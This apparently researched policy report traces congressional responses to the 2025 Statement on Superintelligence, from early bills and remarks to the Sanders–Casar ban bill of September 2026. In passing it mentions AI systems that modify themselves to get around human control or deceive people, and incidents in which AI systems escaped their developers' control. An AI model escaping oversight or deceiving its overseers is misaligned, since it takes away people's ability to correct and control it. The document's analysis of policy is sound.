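1. work effectively on its own for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals;
2. match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks;
3. potentially change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

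The Statement's preamble requires greater ability than the bill does but doesn't mention autonomy or self-modification. A system that outperformed everyone at every task but could not alter itself would therefore be superintelligent under the Statement and not under the bill. The bill's definition, but not the Statement's, would cover a system that only equalled people at most tasks but could rewrite itself and escape its controls.

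The bill uses this definition only to order research and advice. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence, escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would draw up options for "preventing or managing" its development, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

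The word "preventing" is striking in a September 2025 bill with a Republican sponsor. Hawley and Blumenthal were willing to have the government study how to stop superintelligence before FLI asked anyone to prohibit it, and any argument that the Statement changed either man's mind has to account for this. But the same clause would also allow officials to recommend that the government take over superintelligence and build it, which the Statement would forbid.

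The senators didn't publicize the clause. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office, Hawley talks about national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Blumenthal about infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither mentions superintelligence or extinction. They may have thought voters and colleagues would find the familiar dangers more persuasive, or they may have cared most about those dangers.

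The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted light regulation and had introduced his own bill to let AI companies apply for ten-year waivers from federal rules.

### What else was on offer that October

Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* suggests that superintelligence was a minor subject in Congress that autumn. It describes proposals from both parties, most of them about harms that AI was already causing or might soon cause. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wanted AI companies to pay into a fund for retraining workers. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had a bill with Hawley to make AI companies liable under product safety law. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, wanted age checks for companion chatbots. Ed Markey and Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, had written bills against discrimination and other harm from algorithms.

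Of the measures in Roll Call's survey, only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly addresses loss of control. Kelly's plan, which also includes a training fund, comes closest among the rest because it raises the possibility of government agencies attacking AI products before release to find their weaknesses. An industry lobbyist called the plan's tone "hostile". If the industry considered even these proposals hostile, a ban on superintelligence went far beyond anything it expected to have to fight.

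In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove Cruz's moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. Senators could oppose preemption, meaning a federal measure that blocks state laws, to protect children, musicians or states' rights without considering superintelligence. But the vote showed that resistance to the industry's wishes was strong in both parties months before the Statement.

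### Had anyone already called for a prohibition?

When Bernie Sanders announced his bill in September 2026, Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. If Axios is right, no prominent member of Congress had sought one before the Statement or in the ten months after it. A less prominent member could have done so, or a member could have sought a ban with conditions, as FLI did. A member could also have said something at a town hall that no reporter wrote down.

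The closest proposals on record to a ban on developing superintelligence are Krishnamoorthi's rule about release and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's instruction to study prevention. Neither would have stopped a company from developing it.

In the table, "concern" means a stated worry, "oversight" means support for rules, tests or agreements to constrain AI, and "prohibition" means a call to stop development.

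| Member | Date | What they said or proposed | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (D) | May 2023 | Signed the Statement on AI Risk; said in June 2024 that he was still concerned | Concern |
| Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | 2023 | Federal licences for advanced models | Oversight |
| Mitt Romney (R), Jack Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), Angus King (I) | April 2024 | Federal safeguards for the largest models | Oversight |
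| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | 25 June 2025 | Planned AGI Safety Act; no release until "we know it is safe" | Oversight, with a condition on release |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | 25 June 2025 | Called superintelligence an existential threat; asked about loss of control by any country | Concern |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | 25 June 2025 | Wanted the US to win the race to superintelligence | None of the three |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | 25 June 2025 | Agreed that AI building its own successors is a "critical red line" | Concern |
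| Dusty Johnson (R) | 25 June 2025 | Urged urgency, largely about competition with China | Concern |
| Neal Dunn (R) | 25 June 2025 | Worried about AI turning on its users | Concern |
| Seth Moulton (D) | 25 June 2025 | International agreement on extreme uses of AI | Oversight |
| Ro Khanna (D) | 25 June 2025 | Asked about mandatory third-party checks | Interest in oversight |
| Chris Murphy (D) | June 2025 | Attacked the race to "job-killing AGI"; wanted government intervention | Oversight |
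| Mike Rounds (R) | 31 July 2025 | Pentagon steering committee on AGI | None of the three |
| Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Compulsory testing programme; options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence | Oversight |

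## How did members, staff and the White House respond in the first months?

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is the only sitting member of Congress known to have commented on the Statement between its release on 22 October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a two-sentence comment, he said that AI won't fulfil its promise for "human life, health, and prosperity" unless people account for the risks. He urged AI companies and policymakers to take account of the "potential danger" of superintelligence that "these leading thinkers" had pointed out.

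Beyer responded quickly. Mowshowitz quotes him in a post that puts the number of signatures at 32,214, which had risen to almost 65,000 by the time of FLI's October newsletter. Mowshowitz doesn't say where Beyer made the comment, and searches found no other copy of it.

### Did Beyer sign?

Beyer probably did not sign the statement. The only evidence that he did is that Mowshowitz includes him under the heading "comments by signers". FLI's newsletter mentions no sitting member of Congress among the signatories, and FLI would have had good reason to mention Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus. Hardin quotes eleven signatories and does not mention him, but this is weaker evidence, because FLI issued the press release on the first day and Beyer may have commented later. A reader wrote "I don't think he actually signed?" under a copy of Mowshowitz's post, but did not name anyone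 and may have meant someone else.

The Center for AI Safety lists Ted Lieu by name and office on the page for its 2023 statement. Searches found no similar entry for Beyer.

On the scale of responses from a public comment to a bill, Beyer's remark ranks as a weak endorsement of the concern. He treats the danger as serious enough for policymakers to consider, but he cautiously calls it a "potential danger" and attributes the claim to the "leading thinkers" without fully making it himself. He mentions neither a prohibition nor the conditions for ending one.

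### Was this a change for Beyer?

Few members know as much about AI as Don Beyer, a former car dealer and ambassador. He began a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University in 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*. In 2023 he joined Lieu in sponsoring a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. He also worked with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, on a bill to make developers of large models disclose more about their training data. In 2024 he served on the House AI Task Force.

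Beyer was generally hopeful. Miller (2024) reported in *Road to Responsible AI* that he understood why people feared for their jobs but felt "a great deal of optimism", chiefly because of medicine. He expected today's children and grandchildren to live to 110 or 120. In June 2025 he still hoped Congress would act on the task force's recommendations later that year, and he called them "a great running start" (Nextgov, *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*, 2025).

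The first half of Beyer's comment on the Statement repeats his optimism and adds a warning. The second half is newer. Searches found no earlier public remark by him about superintelligence, so the Statement may have prompted his first. If so, he is the best example from these months of a legislator who spoke about the subject because of the Statement. He didn't necessarily change his mind, because he was three years into a machine-learning degree and had very likely met the argument before, and he may never have had a reason to comment on it.

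Beyer's later statements don't show that he changed his mind either. In 2026 he still called himself an "AI optimist", MeriTalk reported. That June, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. In a statement from his office, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*, Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation". This is firmer than his October comment, because it implies that testing should be compulsory. But the danger he named was the models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which were already a problem by then.

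### Did anyone else in Congress mention it?

Web searches on Beyer, Chris Murphy, Bernie Sanders and the Congressional Record (the official transcript of floor proceedings) found no other member who had mentioned the Statement by the end of February 2026. The searches did not cover hearing transcripts, committee websites or a full news archive, so they could have missed a member who brought it up when questioning a witness.

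They found nothing from congressional staff either, on the record or anonymous. Aides rarely comment publicly under their own names, so their silence is weak evidence of what they read or told their bosses. The earliest sign that any staff had used the Statement came five months after its release, in the March 2026 summary of the data-centre moratorium bill, which cites it.

Most of the recorded early reaction came from outside government. In its newsletter summary of the response, the Center for AI Safety described wide press coverage and an argument among commentators on X.

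The timing was bad for getting a response from the House. The federal government had shut down on 1 October, and the House held no votes between 19 September and 12 November. Members were mostly away from Washington when the Statement came out, and it was three weeks old by the time they returned. The Senate kept meeting throughout the shutdown, so the timing does less to explain any lack of response from senators.

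Lack of interest probably mattered more than the calendar. At a Punchbowl News event in 2026, before that year's primaries, Beyer guessed how many of his House colleagues followed AI policy seriously. "My guess is that at 430 people, maybe 25 are paying attention", he said, according to MeriTalk. He added that the others were serious people who lacked technical backgrounds. His figure is one member's impression and covers AI policy in general, so presumably fewer were following the debate about superintelligence.

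If Beyer is even roughly right, most members said nothing because they had no view on a ban. The silence of the two dozen or so who were paying attention is more interesting, particularly that of members who had discussed loss of control at the June 2025 hearing on China. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda had each said things that would have fitted easily into a comment on the Statement, but searches found no comment on it from either.

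Some senators, meanwhile, were moving in another direction. On 6 November, 15 days after the Statement, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution affirming the importance of American "dominance" in AI. Coons said the country's prosperity and safety depend on "our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025)). One can want to beat China at AI and still oppose superintelligence, as Mark Beall more or less did when he testified in June. But a senator who agreed with the Statement would probably have clarified whether the race included superintelligence.

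### Sanders warns about superintelligence without citing the Statement

Sanders talked about superintelligence more than any other member whose remarks from these months turned up. In a Guardian article on 2 December 2025, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote of "a very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He repeated on CNN on 28 December that some experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence soon, according to The Washington Times (2025), although he spent much of the interview on jobs and the motives of billionaires.

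Sanders discussed the subject most fully in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control and "pose an existential threat to the human race". He cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control, and researchers he had met in California. Hinton had signed the Statement, but Sanders didn't mention it. Citing it would have let him add Bengio, several Nobel laureates and an admiral to his list of worried people.

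He also did not call for a ban on superintelligence. He announced that he would soon introduce a bill to ban new AI data centres, which he also called a moratorium. Two of his reasons resemble the Statement's conditions. He said a moratorium would allow time to make sure that AI is "safe and effective", and time for the American people "to determine how AI impacts their lives". The resemblance is too loose to count as borrowing. He gave these reasons alongside concerns about workers, the environment and electricity bills, and as a democratic socialist he would probably want the public to have a say over what billionaires build even without the Statement.

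Sanders's interest in AI also seems to be older than the Statement. In the Guardian article he says he began looking into the technology "several months ago" as the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. By February he was supporting his worries about jobs with figures, saying that nearly 100 million American jobs were at risk within a decade, including those of 47% of truck drivers. He based his worries about extinction on what experts had told him.

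Sanders did reject the idea in Coons and Cotton's resolution. He told the Senate that America should not race China to build "an AI that destroys the planet", because "that is not a race anyone should win". Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner and signatory, had made a similar point when he endorsed the Statement, saying that neither side "wins" by building something it can't control. People had been making that point for years, so Sanders could have heard it from almost anyone worried about AI, including Hinton.

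Sanders did not mention the Statement in the speech, but the summary of his data-centre bill cited it a month later. Other members who did not mention the Statement may have known about it and had no occasion to use it.

### The White House and its critics of the Statement

Searches found no official White House response. Transformer wrote that the Statement "couldn't be further from" the administration's views, and earlier remarks by two officials support this assessment. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. A week before the launch, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the technology. Both men spoke before the Statement appeared, so their remarks suggest how the White House was likely to receive it but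 are not responses to it.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came closest to replying when he endorsed a criticism by his former colleague Dean Ball on X. Ball had left the government by then and spoke only for himself. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Ball, summarised the argument and quoted parts of it.

Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly. His main objection is a dilemma about enforcement:

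- If countries don't coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible, whatever any one country's law says.
- If they do coordinate, they will need a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which would be dangerous in its own right.

By this argument, people who sign commit themselves to either a ban that fails or an authority that most of them would hate. Krishnan agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

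#### Does a ban need a world authority?

In one of two replies, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, said that people may declare a goal before they have a plan for reaching it, then work out the plan together once they know how many others share the goal. Ball partly accepted this, saying that a comparison with the abolition of slavery "makes sense, I suppose". But like Max Tegmark's analogy with child labour, this reply does not help a congressional office decide whether a workable law exists.

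Alexander's better reply was to ask why Ball's version of enforcement, bad as it sounds, would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. People should accept a good deal of intrusive government to prevent it if they think it would probably kill everyone, but almost none if they think the risk is tiny. Ball came close to acknowledging that the dispute about institutions is partly about the size of the threat when he told Tegmark that they disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence.

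Another participant, whom Mowshowitz calls only Simeon, denied that the choice is so stark. Governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating an all-powerful body, and he thought a better design could be as safe as Ball's imagined regime while concentrating much less power. Nuclear inspection partly supports him. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but it has no army and must leave punishment to governments. It could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building a bomb.

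The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has the same tension. Its enforcers would answer to a coalition of states, so it is unfair to call them "unchecked", but they would need intrusive powers over chips and research. Ball's dilemma still applies, but in a weaker form. A ban doesn't need a world dictator, but the fewer powers its enforcers have, the easier it will be to cheat.

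#### The trouble with "until"

Ball's second objection was to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised. He had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a compromise to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Mowshowitz read them the same way and doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

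Ball's position seems odd, since a permanent ban would restrict research at least as much as a temporary one. The most charitable explanation is that "never" sounds like a moral declaration that nobody expects to enforce next year, while "until" sounds like a regulation with a test that someone has to design. Ball also slightly misstates the wording, since the Statement asks for broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", which is a lower standard than proof. Mowshowitz himself doesn't think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

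Scientists can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they can't test a superintelligence before anyone is allowed to build one, so a consensus would have to rest on extrapolation. Aircraft regulators solve a mild version of this problem with test flights, but the Statement would forbid the equivalent test of a superintelligence. None of the replies that Mowshowitz reports addresses this problem, which is probably the strongest remaining objection to the Statement's first condition.

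The Statement's second condition also has problems, because it requires strong public support for something that nobody will have tried. Plenty of inventions have been popular, but people generally warmed to them after using them. A reader of Mowshowitz's post exaggerated the difficulty by asking whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, had ever met both tests.

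#### Is it a "Stop AI" letter?

Krishnan's label doesn't fit the text. The preamble says that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, and the prohibition covers only superintelligence. Mowshowitz also noticed that Krishnan's objection was inconsistent with his earlier statement that he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. If AGI is that far off, a ban on something more advanced would barely affect AI companies for years, so Krishnan had little reason to object.

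That reply works only if regulators can tell which projects lead to superintelligence and leave the rest alone. One signatory who commented under Mowshowitz's post thought they couldn't, because a human-level system becomes superhuman once it has enough hardware to think faster or run as many copies. The commenter saw no way to develop AGI safely and stop there, and wanted the Statement to prohibit AGI as well. Krishnan could have cited this comment to support his position. "Stop AI" would still be an exaggeration, but the ban might have to stop the most advanced general-purpose systems, which the leading companies want to build.

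The Statement uses the word "prohibition", which is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's view that it is not a ban in the usual sense. Russell's reading also leaves out public consent. If he is right, the Statement resembles the rules for new medicines, and Ball's fears about a global authority look overblown. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", which is closer to the text. Supporters can't consistently use Russell's description to reassure critics and the other one to rally the public.

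#### Could the letter backfire?

Mowshowitz, an unlikely ally, lends some support to Ball's charge that the Statement was counterproductive. He wrote that he had been wrong to welcome FLI's 2023 pause letter. In his view, it weakened the Center for AI Safety's more careful statement two months later, and for years opponents used it to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. He thinks the 2025 text avoids this mistake because it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. But Krishnan's "Stop AI" remark, made within days, suggests that opponents would treat it the same way anyway.

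Kokotajlo gave a reason to publish the statement anyway. He recalled people at OpenAI saying that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI", or the public would be angry and not let them build it. If companies fear public opposition, making it visible puts some pressure on them even without a bill. Ball preferred practical, incremental improvements. Mowshowitz also favoured these but didn't expect them to be enough. A member of Congress could support the statement and still work on incremental improvements.

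### What occupied Congress instead

Members who worked on AI that autumn mostly argued about whether states could regulate it. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute who had testified at three hearings, described competition with China as the dominant concern in Congress and state regulation as "a major policy battleground".

The fight over preemption had begun in the spring. House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and in June 2025, when Transformer was celebrating members' new interest in AGI, Congress looked likely to enact this moratorium. The Senate version tied it to federal broadband funds. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's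 main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill. That bill often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it nearly every year. Trump called for a single federal standard that month, and a draft of an executive order against state AI laws leaked to the press.

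Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, was among those who objected to both plans. A letter of 26 November from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill and to scrutinise any executive order closely. It called the earlier attempt to use broadband money "deeply misguided", because states that insisted on reasonable safeguards for AI would lose funds for internet access. The letter's sources include an AI law from Utah, a Republican state, and Governor Gavin Newsom's message on signing California's Senate Bill 53, which suggests an effort to show that state regulation had support in both parties.

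Senate Bill 53 was the part of the preemption fight closest to the Statement's subject. The law requires frontier AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. FLI celebrated it in the same newsletter that announced the Statement's signatures. People concerned about superintelligence had a good reason to oppose preemption, because a federal measure that overrode the bill would have removed one of the few American laws aimed at severe risks from the most capable models.

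Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the final defence bill. Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. MeriTalk's statement that it "preempted most state AI laws" is an overstatement, because a president can't cancel state laws by executive order. Trump instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. He also asked his advisers, including Sacks and Kratsios, to draft a federal law that would override state laws.

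Beyer responded the same day, calling Trump's AI order "a terrible idea" that would create a "lawless Wild West environment for AI companies" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order*, 2025). He argued that Congress had been slow and that states were wisely filling the gap. He later told the Punchbowl audience that it would be "irresponsible not to let the states try" until there was a real federal framework, partly because their experiments show which rules work. He was pessimistic about getting that framework from a Congress that couldn't deal with climate change, immigration or Social Security.

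Searches found no member on either side who cited the Statement in the preemption fight. It would have been awkward to cite. A state could hardly impose the prohibition alone, because a company could move its research out of the state. If anything, a ban on superintelligence calls for national or international law. An advocate of preemption could have used that to argue for federal control, but only by taking superintelligence seriously.

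Beyer had more reason than anyone to connect the order with the Statement, since he had commented on the Statement only seven weeks earlier. But when he, Matsui and Lieu introduced a bill in 2026 to repeal the order, he said he wanted states to remain free to tackle "serious risks" ranging "from algorithmic bias to data privacy and consumer protection", according to Capitol Releases.

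## How did a superintelligence ban reach Congress in September 2026?

Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the Statement word for word in a bill in March 2026, but that bill would only have halted the construction of data centres. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence. They didn't mention the Statement when they announced the ban, and they dropped both of the Statement's conditions.

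### How Sanders arrived at a ban

Sanders first wanted to slow AI down mainly for the sake of workers. He began calling for a moratorium on new data centres in late 2025, and his CNN interview that December was largely a warning about jobs, as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*. Sanders also worried about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. He had written about superintelligence in the Guardian earlier that month, but it was not yet his main argument for slowing AI down.

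Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced their data-centre bill on 25 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first of its kind. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safer and fairer. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains, and prevent new data centres from pushing up electricity bills. The moratorium would end only when one of those laws expressly ended it.

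The bill's findings include the Statement's demand with both its conditions. The drafters credited it to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", without naming the Statement or FLI. They gave more space to FLI's 2023 pause letter, including its title, date and a long extract. They also listed the Statement among calls for "regulation and reasonable pauses", which understates its demand for a prohibition with no end date.

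This is the strongest documentary link between the Statement and a bill in Congress. The draft is dated 24 March, so somebody working for Sanders had seen the sentence by then. But Sanders was using it to support a different policy. His March bill would still have let a company develop superintelligence in an existing data centre, and federal reviewers would have intervened only before release.

On 29 April Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol between American researchers and Chinese colleagues who joined online. The speakers warned that unchecked AI development threatened humanity's existence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). One speaker, FLI president Max Tegmark, complained that AI was less regulated than sandwiches. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing called the idea of a US–China race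 an "inaccurate narrative", Broadband Breakfast reported. His remark was useful to Sanders because fear of losing to China is the most common objection to American limits on AI, although Chinese academics can't commit their government to anything.

By August, Sanders's main theme was loss of control. In a 10 August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) wrote that "almost every day" brought a new story about the companies losing control of their technology, "with potentially cataclysmic results". He announced the ban 24 days later. His statement in his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, opens with nearly the same sentence, so it was probably based on the letter.

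No record was found of Casar discussing superintelligence before 3 September 2026, so it is unclear from public evidence whether he had changed his mind. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of the most left-wing Democrats in the House. In the release, he says that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that Congress should ban systems "too powerful to control".

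On a call with reporters on 23 September, Casar stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he sounded excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him objecting to companies setting safety commitments according to their own tolerance for risk. His objection is therefore narrower than opposition to AI in general. His food truck analogy closely resembles Tegmark's sandwich analogy, but people who want AI regulated often make food comparisons, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a link.

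### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

#### The definition

Sanders and Casar appear to have changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers two kinds of system:

- one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so;
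- one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first half of that definition is broad enough to include a system that only matches people across many tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Axios reported that on the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the proposed ban would cover a product that was already on sale.

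The text they published on 23 September seems to be narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that *beats* human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also uses the word "exceeds". That brings the bill closer to the Statement, but its threshold is still lower because it refers to "most" tasks rather than the "essentially all" in the Statement's preamble.

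"Human cognitive performance" is also ambiguous. The Statement compares AI with all humans, including the best expert in each field. The published descriptions of the bill don't specify whether its standard is the best human or an ordinary one. AI could meet those two standards years apart, since most people are bad at most specialised tasks.

The second half of the definition depends on what a system could do, whatever its makers intend. It covers a dangerous system that is mediocre at many ordinary tasks, which the Statement's definition would miss. But it would be hard to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try to disempower humanity to see if it can. Officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities.

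#### The precursors

The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", presumably to give officials warning signs to look for before anyone has built a superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Published accounts differ on what happens to a system that shows one of these signs. Casar presented them as grounds for a ban. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, and the sponsors say in their 3 September summary that officials would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities". The most likely reading that fits all three accounts is that a developer could not keep or release a system with such an ability but could remove the ability and carry on.

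The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 shows a weakness of this approach. It outlawed some guns by name and others by combinations of features, and manufacturers kept selling similar guns without the listed features. AI developers might likewise release similar systems that fall just outside the definition. The category of deception may instead be too broad. Any chatbot that can write a convincing villain can also lie convincingly, so regulators would have to decide how much deception should count, and in what circumstances.

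#### The pause

Separately from the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. The pause would end once a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill and ten times the maximum in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the treaty's limit but would fall below this threshold. So the pause would allow many capable systems, at least until developers wanted to train much larger successors.

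"Fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending the pause, because it doesn't require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safer. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, while a president who disliked the pause could end it by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules.

#### The new department

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to make or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor frontier AI throughout its life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

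This goes well beyond the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which a company that cooperated with testing could release a system even if the tests went badly. It also directly contradicted the Trump administration's policy. On 1 and 2 September, all the G20 members endorsed principles that advised against new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, co-hosted the work. Sanders and Casar announced their department on 3 September.

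#### The penalties

People who broke or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means dissolving a business or taking away its right to operate. Prison and dissolution are much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the fines Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed. Those fines were at least $1 million a day, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford for a long time.

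#### Other countries

The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The March bill also included an export control, which would have barred sales of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

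The domestic pause would not depend on any of this. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His complaint about voluntary commitments is a fair argument against letting companies regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the concern that China would overtake the United States during a pause. Sanders responded to that concern more directly by urging Trump to negotiate limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence, with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

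### The bill and the Statement side by side

FLI's sentence left a legislator to work out nearly everything about definition and enforcement. The bill supplies most of it.

| Question | The Statement | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Development of superintelligence | Development and deployment of superintelligence |
| How capable must the system be? | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Better than human performance in most domains or tasks, or able to disempower humanity |
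| When could the ban end? | Not before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Never, unless Congress changes the law |
| Who judges whether it is safe? | Doesn't say | Nobody for superintelligence; the new department for other advanced AI |
| What happens to present-day AI? | Doesn't say | A pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, then charters and approvals |
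| Who enforces it? | Doesn't say | A Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| What are the penalties? | Doesn't say | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| What about other countries? | Doesn't say | The US seeks agreements and uses export controls |

The biggest disagreement is over how the ban ends. Sanders and Casar set no conditions under which anyone could build superintelligence. Their expert board would give scientific advice, but it could not lift the ban even if its members all agreed that superintelligence was safe.

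The bill's "permanent" ban differs less from the Statement's conditional one than the word suggests, because a later Congress could repeal it. A statute modelled on the Statement would require someone, perhaps an agency or a court, to decide whether scientists agreed and the public approved. Under the bill, supporters of superintelligence would have to pass a repeal through both chambers and get the president's signature or override a veto, which is arguably a rough test of public buy-in. The Statement is stricter in one respect, since it also requires scientific consensus. Congress could repeal the bill's ban while most experts still thought superintelligence was dangerous.

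The bill attaches its conditions to the pause instead. Work on advanced AI could resume under federal rules, but superintelligence would stay illegal. Those terms would suit signatories such as Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who called superintelligence unnecessary. Bengio, who spoke of advancing towards superintelligence safely, would find them harder to accept, and Stuart Russell could hardly say that this bill is less than a ban.

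Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who attacked the Statement, had said he would have kept quiet about a text that simply said "never". Sanders and Casar's bill comes close to that. But Ball also complained that any effective ban needs enforcers with alarming powers, and this applies more strongly to a bill with prison terms and a new department than it did to a petition.

### Did the Statement lead to the bill?

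The September release doesn't mention the Statement or any of its signatories. Sanders and Casar based their case on that summer's incidents, in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and on promises the companies had made. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not make a system safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way to hold the companies to those commitments.

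Sanders had argued differently in the spring. His March bill quoted two open letters, and his office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 letter along with remarks by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in favour of slowing down. By September Sanders could point to accidents, and he may have felt he no longer needed open letters.

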